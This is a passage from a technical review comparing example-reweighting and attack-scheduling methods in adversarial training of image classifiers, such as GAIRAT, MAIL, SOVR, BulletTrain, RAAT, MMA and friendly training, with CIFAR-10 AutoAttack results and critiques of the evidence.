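| GAIRAT, $\lambda=0$ | 0.00005 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MAIL-AT | 0.00005 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

MAIL-AT gives the guarded image the same negligible weight as GAIRAT does, despite using a better measure of distance, and gives the misclassified image two and a half times the weight of the boundary image. MAIL-TRADES weights the images far more evenly, with the largest weight about three times the smallest.

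Wang and colleagues compared weights based on step counts ($\kappa$) with weights based on margins, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaging AutoAttack results over five runs. They emphasised that margin weights beat $\kappa$ weights with every loss. Judging whether either kind of weighting helps also requires the unweighted results, which they report separately.

| Loss | No weights (%) | $\kappa$ weights (%) | Margin weights (%) |
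|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.90 | 36.32 | 44.10 |
| MART | 48.40 | 46.00 | 47.20 |
| TRADES | 48.10 | 44.40 | 50.60 |

With the standard loss and with MART, unweighted training did best. Margin weights outperformed step-count weights mostly because step-count weights made results worse than using no weights. Margin weights helped only with TRADES, where they added 2.5 points. On WideResNet-32-10 that gain shrank to half a point (53.90% against 53.40%), which is close to the variation between runs. On the same network, MAIL-AT again did worse than standard adversarial training (47.10% against 48.46%).

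The PGD results from the same experiments are misleading. On ResNet-18, MAIL-AT reached 55.25% accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack, more than six points above standard adversarial training, but it was slightly less robust under AutoAttack. A weighting method can therefore greatly improve robustness to the attack used in training without improving robustness to stronger attacks.

Independent tests confirm that GAIRAT lowers robustness and suggest that MAIL-AT may do more harm than Wang and colleagues found. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy with the standard loss. Wang and colleagues obtained its GAIRAT figure of 33.35% and the 36.32% above in separate comparisons, although both used ResNet-18.

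| Source | Network | Standard (%) | GAIRAT (%) | MAIL-AT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 44.90 | 33.35 | 44.22 |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10 | 48.46 | 40.30 | 47.10 |
| Gao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 48.57 | 32.57 | not tested |
| Kanai and colleagues | ResNet-18 variant | 48.0 | 37.7 | 39.6 |
| Kanai and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9 | 41.8 | 43.3 |

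The success of MAIL-TRADES could be due to its milder weights or its different loss. ARoW suggests that both helped, since its small gain also came from moderate weights on a KL term. But $\kappa$ weights lowered robustness even with TRADES, so applying weights to the KL term isn't enough to protect robustness.

### Why extra weight does little for hard examples

Kanai and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why weighting cross-entropy fails to widen the margins of difficult examples. They consider a simplified problem in which gradient descent moves the logits of one image directly, starting from zero. With $K$ classes, a weight $w$ and a long training time $t$, the logit margin grows roughly as

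$$m_{\mathrm{CE}} \approx \ln(Kwt).$$

The margin depends on the logarithm of the weight, so doubling the weight adds only $\ln 2$, about 0.7, to the margin. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.00005 subtracts about 10, provided training lasts long enough for the approximation to hold. Severe reweighting can therefore shrink the margins of guarded images a lot while barely increasing those of difficult images. A real network can't set each image's logits separately, but the calculation agrees with the margins Kanai and colleagues observed.

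They therefore change the loss for difficult images instead of its weight. Their one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}} = -z_y + \sum_k \ln\big(1+e^{z_k}\big).$$

In the simplified problem, this loss makes the margin grow as about $2\ln(wt)$, so it eventually becomes twice the margin under cross-entropy, whatever the weights. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the measured ratio of the two margins was 1.87 at the last epoch.

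Their method, SOVR, applies this loss to the images with the smallest logit margins in each batch and ordinary cross-entropy to the rest. On the ResNet-18 variant, SOVR reached 49.4% accuracy under AutoAttack when it applied the new loss to 40% of each batch, compared with 48.0% for standard training. On WideResNet-34-10, SOVR reached 53.1% and standard training reached 51.9%. Combining SOVR with TRADES gave 49.8% on the ResNet-18 variant and 53.3% on WideResNet-34-10, compared with 48.8% and 52.9% for TRADES alone.

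Applying the new loss to every image gave larger margins but also more overfitting, and the model was less robust than when the loss was applied selectively. This is better evidence than anything from GAIRAT or MAIL-AT for treating difficult examples differently. But the selected group includes misclassified images as well as those near the boundary, and the improvement over TRADES is only 0.4 to 1.0 points.

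EWAT, which weights attacked images by the entropy of the network's predictions, had less effect. In the same tests, it reached 48.2% on the ResNet-18 variant, 0.2 points above standard training, and 51.6% on the larger network, 0.3 points below, but it gained two points on SVHN.

### Local and learned weights

Gao and colleagues think the main flaw in giving boundary examples more weight is the assumption that an image is equally vulnerable to every attack. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images once by vulnerability to PGD and once by vulnerability to CW. Many of the 10,000 images most vulnerable to one attack were not among the 10,000 most vulnerable to the other. An image that looks safe under the training attack may therefore still need attention.

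Locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT) creates both a PGD and a CW version of each image. Each version's weight depends on how well that attack succeeds, and a term for the original image is meant to keep training from ignoring any image. The PGD weight is $2\sqrt{1-p_y(x')}$, which gives 1.10 for image A and 1.95 for image C. This weighting is again much milder than GAIRAT's.

LRAT fixed GAIRAT's collapse, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was about the same as without reweighting. On ResNet-18 it was 48.60%, against 48.57% for standard adversarial training. On WideResNet-32-10 and on SVHN it was slightly lower than with standard adversarial training, and adding LRAT to TRADES raised accuracy by at most 0.1 points. LRAT did improve accuracy under CW, by 0.75 points on ResNet-18, but CW was one of the attacks used in training. LRAT also requires more computation because it generates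 two attacked versions of each image.

BiLAW learns the weights instead of using a fixed formula. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* describes a small second network that receives the difference between the probability of the true class and that of every class. This gives more information than the gap to the strongest rival, because the attack often changes the prediction to a class other than that rival. Training repeats three steps:

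1. The classifier makes a trial update with the current weights.
2. The weighting network changes its parameters to reduce the trial classifier's loss on attacked validation images.
3. The classifier returns to its earlier parameters and makes the real update with the new weights.

An image's weight tends to rise if learning from it also reduces the validation loss. This comes closer to measuring influence than counting attack steps does. Ships and automobiles received mostly low weights, while birds, cats and other animals received more of the high ones. Low-weight images typically showed one centred object on a plain background, while high-weight images often had unusual poses, cluttered backgrounds or several objects. The class pattern fits the earlier finding by Losch and colleagues that attacking only cats during training protected the other classes much better than attacking only cars.

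With WideResNet-32-10, BiLAW reached 51.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for standard training. Combined with TRADES, it reached 53.6%, compared with 52.1% for TRADES alone. The test used only 1,000 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Adding BiLAW to TRADES raised clean accuracy more, from 83.1% to 87.1%. On CIFAR-100, the combined method improved clean accuracy by 6.3 points and AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.3.

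A simpler version weighted each image by how well its gradient agreed with the validation gradient. It reached 42.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, five points below standard training. Estimating which images help at a given moment is therefore not enough, perhaps because the estimate changes too much from batch to batch. Weights computed as a function of the margins are smoother.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

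Some newer methods weight examples by something other than distance from the boundary. HICAT, from *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), adjusts its loss terms according to a background-bias score for each image. On CIFAR-10, it reached 54.56% accuracy under AutoAttack with a separate weight for each image, 53.73% with one weight per class and 52.99% with fixed weights. This comparison isolates the effect of weighting better than most, and AutoAttack is a strong attack, so the 1.6-point gain over fixed weights is good evidence for weighting images individually. It doesn't show that examples near the boundary deserve more weight.

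*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) weights examples individually in adversarial distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of a robust teacher. Its method, SAAD, reached about 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with either of two teachers, compared with about 45% for IGDM, another distillation method. The two methods may differ in more than their weights, so the full five-point gap can't be attributed to weighting. Raising SAAD's weighting parameter $\beta$ too far substantially reduced accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack, which also suggests that strong weights are risky.

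These gains are modest compared with what other changes to training can achieve. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) presents a fast training method that doesn't reweight examples. Over four runs with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as MAIL-TRADES achieved in 2021.

### Giving boundary examples more attack steps

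Boundary examples may deserve more computation even if they don't deserve more weight. BulletTrain does not change the loss weights, but saves time by running ten attack steps on boundary images, two on guarded images and none on misclassified images. However, distinguishing boundary images from guarded ones requires an attack, and running it on every image would cancel the savings.

Hua and colleagues therefore estimate the groups from the clean predictions. They compute the variance of each image's class probabilities, which is high when the network strongly favours one class, and make it negative if the image is misclassified. For images A, B and C, this score is 0.161, 0.021 and −0.036. Among the correctly classified images, BulletTrain treats the highest-scoring ones as guarded and the others as boundary images. It estimates the share of guarded images from robust accuracy on recent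 batches, reduced by a fifth to be cautious.

If the boundary, guarded and misclassified shares are $F_B$, $F_R$ and $F_O$, and the groups get $N_B$, $N_R$ and $N_O$ steps, the theoretical speed-up over an $N$-step attack is

$$\frac{N+1}{F_BN_B+F_RN_R+F_ON_O+1}.$$

The extra 1 is for the network's own update. With the shares given earlier for TRADES on CIFAR-10, the expected speed-up is 11/4.88, or about 2.3. The measured speed-up was 2.2, enough to cut the 44.8-hour training run to about 20 hours. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 85.89%. With MART, training was 1.9 times as fast.

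When Hua and colleagues gave every image three attack steps, training was 2.5 times as fast but robust accuracy dropped to 53.52%. With five steps for boundary images, two for guarded ones and none for misclassified ones, training was 2.7 times as fast and robust accuracy was 56.17%. Concentrating the attack on boundary images therefore works better than weakening it uniformly. Hua and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, though the 1,000-step PGD tests with TRADES make a large undetected loss of robustness less likely.

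Ye and colleagues attack only a quarter of each batch, favouring images with small logit margins, and save less time. Training on CIFAR-10 took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a saving of 22%, though they describe it as nearly twice as fast. They also tried choosing images whose gradients matched the batch average, which gave 32.19% accuracy under a 40-step attack, eight points lower than choosing by margin. They list AutoAttack among their tests but report no results for it.

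BulletTrain also shows that concentrating on the boundary has limits. When Hua and colleagues stopped attacking guarded images altogether, training with TRADES became 2.7 times as fast as the original, but robust accuracy fell from 56.35% to 52.10%. Guarded images make up more than half of the training set, and attacking each of them for just two steps had kept robust accuracy over four points higher.

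## Does robustness come from the easier examples instead?

GAIRAT and MAIL assume that images near the decision boundary matter most for robustness. Two other studies suggest otherwise. *Robust Alignment* (Wang et al., 2026) found that weakening the attack on the images closest to the boundary hardly changed robust accuracy. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (Ge, Li et al., 2023) found that extra robustness training reduces clean accuracy less when applied to easy images than to hard ones.

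Both results support treating the most vulnerable images more gently. Neither shows that easy images influence robustness more, because the groups in the 2026 experiment probably differed greatly in size, and Ge and colleagues had to change the weights on easy images much more to get a similar effect.

### Weakening the attack on the closest images

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with ordinary PGD training, except that they kept misclassified images clean throughout. They used the weak attack of 0.8/255 described earlier to separate the boundary examples from the other correctly classified images. They then trained the network again several times, cutting the perturbation for one group to 0.8/255 or zero while attacking the other at the full 8/255.

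When Wang and colleagues gave the boundary examples the weak perturbation or none, robust accuracy hardly changed. Clean accuracy varied, and a suitable perturbation improved it. Weakening the attack on the non-boundary examples instead reduced robust accuracy substantially. They report these results as curves, without stating the final accuracies or the number of images in each group.

The missing group sizes matter, but they can be estimated. In *BulletTrain*, the full attack flipped correct predictions on 28% to 30% of CIFAR-10 images on average. If their distances from the boundary are spread evenly, a tenth of them, or about 3% of all images, would flip at 0.8/255. Test results in *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) suggest a similar figure. The accuracy of a standard adversarially trained network fell from 85.14% on clean images to 67.73% at 4/255, which works out at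 about 3.5 points for the first 0.8/255. The boundary group therefore probably contained around 1,500 of the 50,000 training images, and the non-boundary group more than 20 times as many.

A difference of that size could produce the whole contrast. Losch and colleagues got nearly full robustness while attacking only half of the training images, so sparing any 3% of them, near the boundary or not, should have almost no effect. Sparing most of the training set is a far larger change. A fair control would weaken the attack on a random 3% of non-boundary images, but Wang and colleagues report no such run.

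The group sizes may also have changed between runs. Wang and colleagues' training method sorts images by the current network's predictions. If the experiment did the same, a network trained on few attacked images would be easier to fool at 0.8/255, so more images would have moved into the boundary group and received the full attack.

Cutting the budget to 0.8/255 also affects the two groups differently. By definition, the weaker attack still fools the network on every boundary example but fails on every non-boundary example. This objection doesn't apply to the runs without any perturbation, where boundary examples made little difference either.

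Because the experiment kept misclassified images clean, many of the hardest images were not attacked even in the baseline, so the result doesn't show whether attacking them helps. It also doesn't explain the 13% experiment, where the baseline attacked every image.

Group size can't explain the effect on clean accuracy, though. If about 3% of the images can visibly change clean accuracy, each has an unusually large influence on it, even if its influence on robustness is ordinary or small.

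### From the experiment to RAAT

Wang and colleagues concluded that full perturbations of boundary images act as noise. The network can't learn a general pattern from them, so it bends the decision boundary around individual images and classifies new ones less well. They propose that a network's internal representation should instead change steadily as the perturbation grows, provided the predicted label stays the same. For a clean image $x$, its attacked version $x'$ and the representation $h$ at any layer, they write this as

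$$h\big(x+\mu(x'-x)\big)-h(x)=\mu\,\big(h(x')-h(x)\big),\qquad 0\le\mu\le1 .$$

Halfway to the attacked image, for example, the representation should have made half of its total change. A representation that stays constant along the whole path also satisfies the equation, but Wang and colleagues want to discourage that.

The idea builds on *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, which compared a network's logits on clean and attacked test images. After adversarial training, the logits moved less on images where the attack succeeded (the failure cases) than on the other images. After ordinary training, with random noise in place of the attack, the logits moved more on the failure cases. The paper infers that adversarial training learns the failure cases too thoroughly. But if an image has a small margin, a small change in its logits is enough to flip the prediction, so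 sorting images by whether the attack succeeds tends to put small changes among the failure cases. The finding is therefore weak evidence of excessive learning, especially as the network never trained on these test images.

Wang and colleagues' method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), attacks each image at both budgets. If the weak attack succeeds, the network trains on the weakly attacked version $x''$, and otherwise on the fully attacked version $x'$. Calling the chosen version $\tilde{x}$, the loss is

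$$\ell = L\big(p(\tilde{x}),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big(h(x)=y\big)\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p(\beta u'+(1-\beta)v')\,\big\|\,\beta p(u)+(1-\beta)p(v)\big),$$

where $h(x)$ now means the predicted class, as in the earlier sections. The images $u$ and $v$ are two randomly cropped or flipped copies of $x$, and $u'$ and $v'$ are their attacked versions. The second term blends the attacked copies in random proportions and asks the network to give the blend the same mixture of its clean predictions. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. As written, the loss also gives most misclassified images the weak attack, because they usually stay misclassified at 0.8/255. RAAT therefore doesn't follow the experiment exactly, where those images stayed clean.

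RAAT++ replaces the cross-entropy with MART's boosted version and adds MART's weighted KL term. The table gives averages over three runs on CIFAR-10. Cons-AT, one of the comparison methods, trains the network to make similar predictions on two attacked copies of an image, but has no special rule for boundary examples.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean (%) | ResNet-18, AutoAttack (%) | WideResNet-28-10, clean (%) | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack (%) |
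|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.92 | 46.74 | 87.49 | 50.96 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 | 85.35 | 51.88 |
| MART | 77.93 | 46.70 | 82.78 | 50.89 |
| Cons-AT | 83.42 | 47.72 | 86.90 | 50.83 |
| RAAT | 83.69 | 47.94 | 87.54 | 51.76 |
| RAAT++ | 79.70 | 47.50 | 82.80 | 52.10 |

RAAT is more robust than standard training by 1.2 points on the smaller network and 0.8 on the larger, with no loss of clean accuracy. This lead is larger under a ten-step PGD attack (2.7 points on ResNet-18) than under AutoAttack. RAAT's advantage over TRADES is mostly in clean accuracy. On ResNet-18 it beats Cons-AT by only 0.2 points under AutoAttack, about as much as the results vary between runs, so the rule for boundary examples may contribute little to robustness there.

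Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of RAAT separately and report that each improved both clean and robust accuracy. This is slightly at odds with their main finding that perturbing boundary examples less has no effect on robustness, but the gain may be small. They also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger training method that averages the network's parameters. With a PreActResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.72% to 51.65% and clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76%.

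### Separate weights for accuracy and robustness

Ge and colleagues used a much broader grouping, based on the history of each image. After every epoch $t$, they update a running average of the probability that the network gives the true class under attack:

$$c^{t}=\alpha\,c^{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,p_y(x').$$

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.9 and an image with a score of 0.20 reaches a probability of 0.70, its score rises only to 0.25. One good epoch therefore hardly changes the ranking. If images A, B and C kept their attacked probabilities from the earlier table, their scores would be 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05.

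Ge and colleagues call the lowest-scoring 30% "accuracy-crucial" and the highest-scoring 30% "robustness-crucial". These names reflect their conclusion, but the score measures only how hard or easy an image is to classify under attack.

They first compared seven training methods on test images grouped in the same way. The methods differed mainly in their clean accuracy on the hardest images and their robust accuracy on the easiest. This is partly a result of the grouping, because robust accuracy on the hardest images was only about 15% and clean accuracy on the easiest was about 95%, so neither had much room to vary.

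Ge and colleagues' training experiment is more informative. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, which normally gives the clean cross-entropy a weight of 1 (the accuracy weight) and the KL term a weight of 6 (the robustness weight). They ranked the training images just before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 50, then changed one of the two weights for one group of images. All other images kept the normal weights.

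| Change | On the hardest 30% | On the easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy weight raised to 1.5 | Clean accuracy rises markedly, with severe robust overfitting | Little effect |
| Accuracy weight cut to 0.5 | Clean accuracy drops a lot, with less robust overfitting | Little effect |
| Robustness weight raised | To 8: a small robustness gain for the clean accuracy lost | To 18: a larger robustness gain for less clean accuracy lost |
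| Robustness weight cut | To 4: more clean accuracy gained, with less robustness lost | To 1: less clean accuracy gained for the robustness lost |

The best trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy therefore comes from putting less weight on robustness for hard images and more for easy ones. But for the same change in weight, the hard images appear to have had *more* effect. Ge and colleagues raised or lowered the robustness weight by a third on the hardest images, while on the easiest they tripled it or cut it to a sixth. They explain that they chose these larger changes to make the curves move by a comparable amount. The greater effect of hard images is what one would expect from the KL term, which is nearly twice as large for image C (0.21) as for image A (0.12).

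### How earlier methods treat the two groups

Ge and colleagues used their grouping to compare earlier methods. The next table gives their assessment of how each method treats the hardest images and how it performs relative to TRADES. TEAT averages predictions over epochs to keep the network from memorising difficult images.

| Method | Robustness training on the hardest images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust overfitting |
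|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | More | Lower | Higher | Worse |
| GAIRAT | More | Lower | Higher | Worse |
| Friendly adversarial training | Less | Higher | Lower | Better |
| TEAT | Less | Higher | Higher | Better |
| Ge and colleagues | Less, with more on the easiest | Higher | Higher | Better |

They also include self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of individual images during training, and rate it more robust than TRADES but less accurate on clean images.

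Two of these ratings conflict with other evidence. GAIRAT is far less robust than TRADES under AutoAttack, so its rating of "higher" can be true only for weaker attacks. In MART's original tests, robust overfitting was milder than with TRADES, not worse. The pattern in clean accuracy is more believable, since methods that emphasize the hardest images more lose some accuracy and methods that emphasize them less gain some.

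Ge and colleagues turned their finding into a simple rule. They rank all $M$ training images by score and give the image at rank $r$ a robustness weight of

$$\lambda_r=\lambda_{\min}+\frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}{M-1}\,(r-1).$$

With weights ranging from 1 to 15, the hardest image gets a weight of 1, the middle one about 8 and the easiest 15. Adding this weighting rule to TRADES gave higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, and higher clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy, but these comparisons used PGD-20. Raising the maximum weight, $\lambda_{\max}$, from 10 to 20 also reduced the drop in robustness late in training.

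For single-step training, Ge and colleagues applied the same rule to the length of the attack step and tested the results with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the rule raised the robust accuracy of GradAlign, a method designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, from 38.41% to 40.58%, and its clean accuracy from 75.96% to 76.50%. With FastAT, a simpler method, clean accuracy rose from 76.13% to 89.22%, but robust accuracy fell from 38.94% to 37.27%. The rule also kept FastAT from collapsing during 100 epochs of training. Some of these gains may come from a different average step length, since Ge and colleagues tuned the range of step lengths. Still, GradAlign's gain of about two points under AutoAttack is better evidence than the PGD curves.

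### MMA: a separate budget for each image

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) had already softened the attack on vulnerable images in 2018. Ding and colleagues define an image's margin as the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it:

$$d(x,y)=\min\|\delta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad h(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

MMA trains the model to increase this margin for each correctly classified image, up to a limit $d_{\max}$, and trains on misclassified images without perturbing them. It perturbs each correctly classified image just enough to reach the decision boundary. To find that point, it runs PGD with the budget it last used for the image, then shortens or lengthens the resulting perturbation without changing its direction. An image close to the boundary may get a budget of 1/255, and one far from it 14/255.

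The argument for easier examples is that training with a fixed attack budget can make an image less robust if the budget exceeds the image's margin, the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. Suppose an image has a margin of 2/255 but training attacks it at 8/255. An update can lower the loss at 8/255 while shrinking the margin to 1/255. Ding and colleagues proved that reducing the loss at a fixed budget raises a lower bound on the margin if the budget is smaller than the margin, but only an upper bound if it is larger. Reducing the loss exactly at the boundary increases the margin itself, provided the update is small enough.

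In practice, MMA finds the crossing point with a smoother loss, $\ln\big((1-p_y)/p_y\big)$, which reaches zero when the true class has a probability of ½. Image B already has a probability of 0.50 when clean, so it would get no perturbation. Every image that MMA attacks reaches this same probability, so the gradient for its true-class logit has a size of 0.50. Standard training, by contrast, gives image C a gradient about three times as large as image A's. MMA therefore weakens the attack on hard images and also makes them dominate the update less. The final loss adds a clean term with a weight of one third, because training without it made the loss so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

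Ding and colleagues tracked the $\ell_2$ margins of 500 training images. At the end of standard adversarial training, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% for MMA. They say that standard adversarial training "gives up" on hard images. However, they trained the standard network with a budget of 2.5, five times the $\ell_2$ limit common on CIFAR-10, which may have left more images with small margins than usual.

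With $d_{\max}$ at 32/255, MMA kept 47.18% accuracy under a large collection of PGD attacks at 8/255, slightly above the 46.47% for standard training. At 16/255 its lead was larger, 18.91% to 12.33%. Under AutoAttack, MMA's accuracy at 8/255 fell to 41.44%, while the larger network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04%. In the comparison compiled by Wang and colleagues for PreActResNet-18, MMA has high clean accuracy (85.50%) but only 37.20% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results also weaken one piece of evidence that misclassified images can safely be left unperturbed in training, because that evidence relied on MMA's good score under PGD-20.

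MMA performs well in some settings. When Croce and Hein tested a version trained for $\ell_2$ perturbations of 0.5, AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.09 points, to 66.09%. On MNIST, MMA's robust accuracy was 91.40%, compared with 88.50% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Sparing vulnerable images can't by itself explain MMA's weakness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because MMA also changes the attack on guarded images, often using budgets far above 8/255.

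### Friendly adversarial training

Friendly adversarial training keeps the usual maximum budget but stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies the image. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* describes an ideal version that finds the attacked image with the *lowest* loss among those the network misclassifies by at least a small margin $\rho$. If no permitted perturbation causes a mistake, the method uses the one with the highest loss, as in standard adversarial training.

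A setting $\tau$ controls how many more steps the attack takes after the model's first error. With $\tau=0$ and steps of 2/255, the attack on image B stops at 6/255 instead of continuing to 8/255. Image A gets all ten steps, and image C, which the model misclassifies from the start, is left unchanged. With $\tau=1$, image C gets one step.

The paper stops attacks early because a full attack can push an image deep into the region of another class. The network must then fit images that have similar internal representations but different labels. The paper illustrates this with a small network and two CIFAR-10 classes. The network's representations of the two classes were clearly separate on clean images, mixed heavily under 20-step PGD, and mixed much less when the attack stopped at the first error.

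As $\tau$ increased, clean accuracy kept falling, but robust accuracy levelled off at about $\tau=2$ after an initial rise. The last few attack steps on already misclassified images thus seem to reduce clean accuracy without adding robustness. Stopping early also saves computation, mostly at the start of training, when the network is easy to fool. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps, so training gets harder without a fixed schedule.

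With a WideResNet-32-10, friendly training reached 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for standard training. Early stopping also allowed larger training budgets. With a budget of 16/255, clean accuracy was 87.00% and PGD-20 accuracy, still tested at 8/255, rose to 49.86%.

Unlike MMA, friendly training has done well under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists a friendly-trained WideResNet-34-10 with 84.52% clean and 53.51% robust accuracy, slightly above the 53.08% for TRADES on the same architecture. But this model probably combines early stopping with TRADES and a training budget of 16/255, since the paper reports 84.39% clean accuracy for that combination. The result shows that early stopping can be compatible with good robustness, but it doesn't establish that friendly training without TRADES is as robust as TRADES.

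### Are boundary examples less important after all?

The 2026 experiment contradicts the idea that robustness depends mostly on the images closest to the boundary, but not the evidence from *BulletTrain*, because Wang and colleagues count every image that flips between 0.8/255 and 8/255 as non-boundary. That group includes image B as well as guarded images such as A. The large loss of robustness when the whole group went without a full attack could therefore come mainly from images like B. Testing this would require weakening the attack on each kind separately, using equal numbers of images.

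Weakening an attack is also different from giving an image less weight. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* notes that friendly training and MMA both stop an attack once the image is misclassified, but weight all the resulting images equally. Its method, GAIRAT, combines friendly attacks with higher weights near the boundary, so the two ideas can be used together. Choosing one over the other doesn't predict success either. In Wang and colleagues' comparison for PreActResNet-18, GAIRAT has 37.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as MMA.

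The case for gentler treatment is stronger for clean accuracy than for robustness. Friendly training, Ge and colleagues' rule for single-step training, and the right perturbation of boundary images in the 2026 experiment all improved clean accuracy, usually with little change in robustness. A plausible reason is that a full attack on a vulnerable image trains the network to extend that image's label into a region containing clean images of another class.

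Combining the two accuracies into one score can hide this difference. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues rank methods by the average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy. MAIL scores 41.59 and AWP, which also perturbs the network's parameters during training, scores 40.16. Yet AWP is more robust, with 25.16% accuracy under AutoAttack against MAIL's 22.44%. MAIL ranks higher only because its clean accuracy is 5.6 points higher.

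## What happens when the hardest examples are removed?

Removing the hardest images altogether tends to lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy, by a point or two on CIFAR-10. Gentler attacks on vulnerable images, by contrast, mostly improved clean accuracy and left robustness about the same. The gain in robustness from removal depends on how many images are removed, how large the perturbations are and, it seems, which classes lose the most images. This gain also seems hard to reconcile with the 13% experiment, where robustness fell drastically because misclassified images stayed in the training set without perturbation.

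### Removing a fifth of CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 and removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest images improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, whereas removing the easiest images hardly changed clean accuracy.

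In a companion series of runs with the same baseline figures, Lee and colleagues removed the selected images only after training on every image for the first 90 of 110 epochs. The first cut in the learning rate, which is when robust overfitting usually sets in, came ten epochs later. They scored each run at its best checkpoint with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that adapts its random starting points and drops images it has little chance of fooling. The table very probably uses the same settings. If so, the gain is more than protection against late overfitting, because the baseline also benefits from early stopping.

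The companion runs removed up to 35% of the images. Robust accuracy rose until about the hardest 20% were gone, then declined. One would expect this if every image gives the network some useful information and only the hardest do enough harm to outweigh it. The turning point changes with the perturbation budget, so 20% isn't a general rule.

The budget also affects whether removal helps. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10% of training examples.

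| Budget | Standard, all images (%) | Standard, 10% removed (%) | TRADES, all images (%) | TRADES, 10% removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.80 | 52.56 | 54.08 | 54.64 |
| 4/255 | 71.96 | 72.64 | 73.50 | 73.32 |
| 2/255 | 83.04 | 82.70 | 84.29 | 83.69 |

Removing the hardest examples helps both methods at 8/255 and neither at 2/255. Each difference is under one percentage point, and with 10,000 test images each figure has a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points, so no single comparison is strong evidence. The overall trend is more believable because the longer series of runs also shows it.

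At 8/255, removing the hardest 10% of training examples also raised robust accuracy on three other datasets, with both training methods. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 0.7 points for standard training and 1.0 for TRADES. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, they were 0.03 points for standard training and 1.75 for TRADES. The largest gain, from 35.20% to 40.87%, came with standard training on SVHN, but that baseline was unusually weak. TRADES started from 47.46% there and gained only 0.3 points.

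An evaluation with ordinary PGD would have missed much of this. Under PGD, robust accuracy fell in four of the eight comparisons, including both on CIFAR-10, where the standard network's accuracy dropped from 56.44% to 56.18%.

### Is it the images or the smaller training set?

Lee and colleagues had no run in which they removed random images. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, had already made that comparison. They score an image by its learning stability, the share of the $T$ training epochs in which the network classifies it correctly under attack:

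$$s(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big(h_t(x')=y\big),$$

where $h_t$ is the network's prediction at epoch $t$. An image that the network gets right under attack in 60 of 200 epochs scores 0.3. They combined the rankings from several training runs and called the images with the lowest scores "low-quality", although most of them have correct labels. Many are simply ambiguous.

They then trained a PreActResNet-18 from scratch on smaller and smaller sets, removing images either at random or in order of score, starting with the lowest-scoring, least stable images. Random removal quickly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. When the least stable images were removed first, standard adversarial training lost less than a point after 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, was removed. Removing only the very lowest-scoring images raised robust accuracy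 above that of the full set on CIFAR-10. With TRADES, it did so on the other two datasets as well. These figures come from the best checkpoint, so early stopping can't explain them.

This is the strongest evidence that it matters which images the network trains on, because the network does well despite the handicap of a smaller training set. It also weakens a possible objection to the results of Lee and colleagues, that any change to the data late in training might have helped.

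On CIFAR-10, removing the hardest images also eliminated robust overfitting once about 30% of the images were gone with standard adversarial training, or 50% with TRADES. Removing images at random left it in place at almost every size. Its disappearance is unusual because overfitting normally gets worse with less data.

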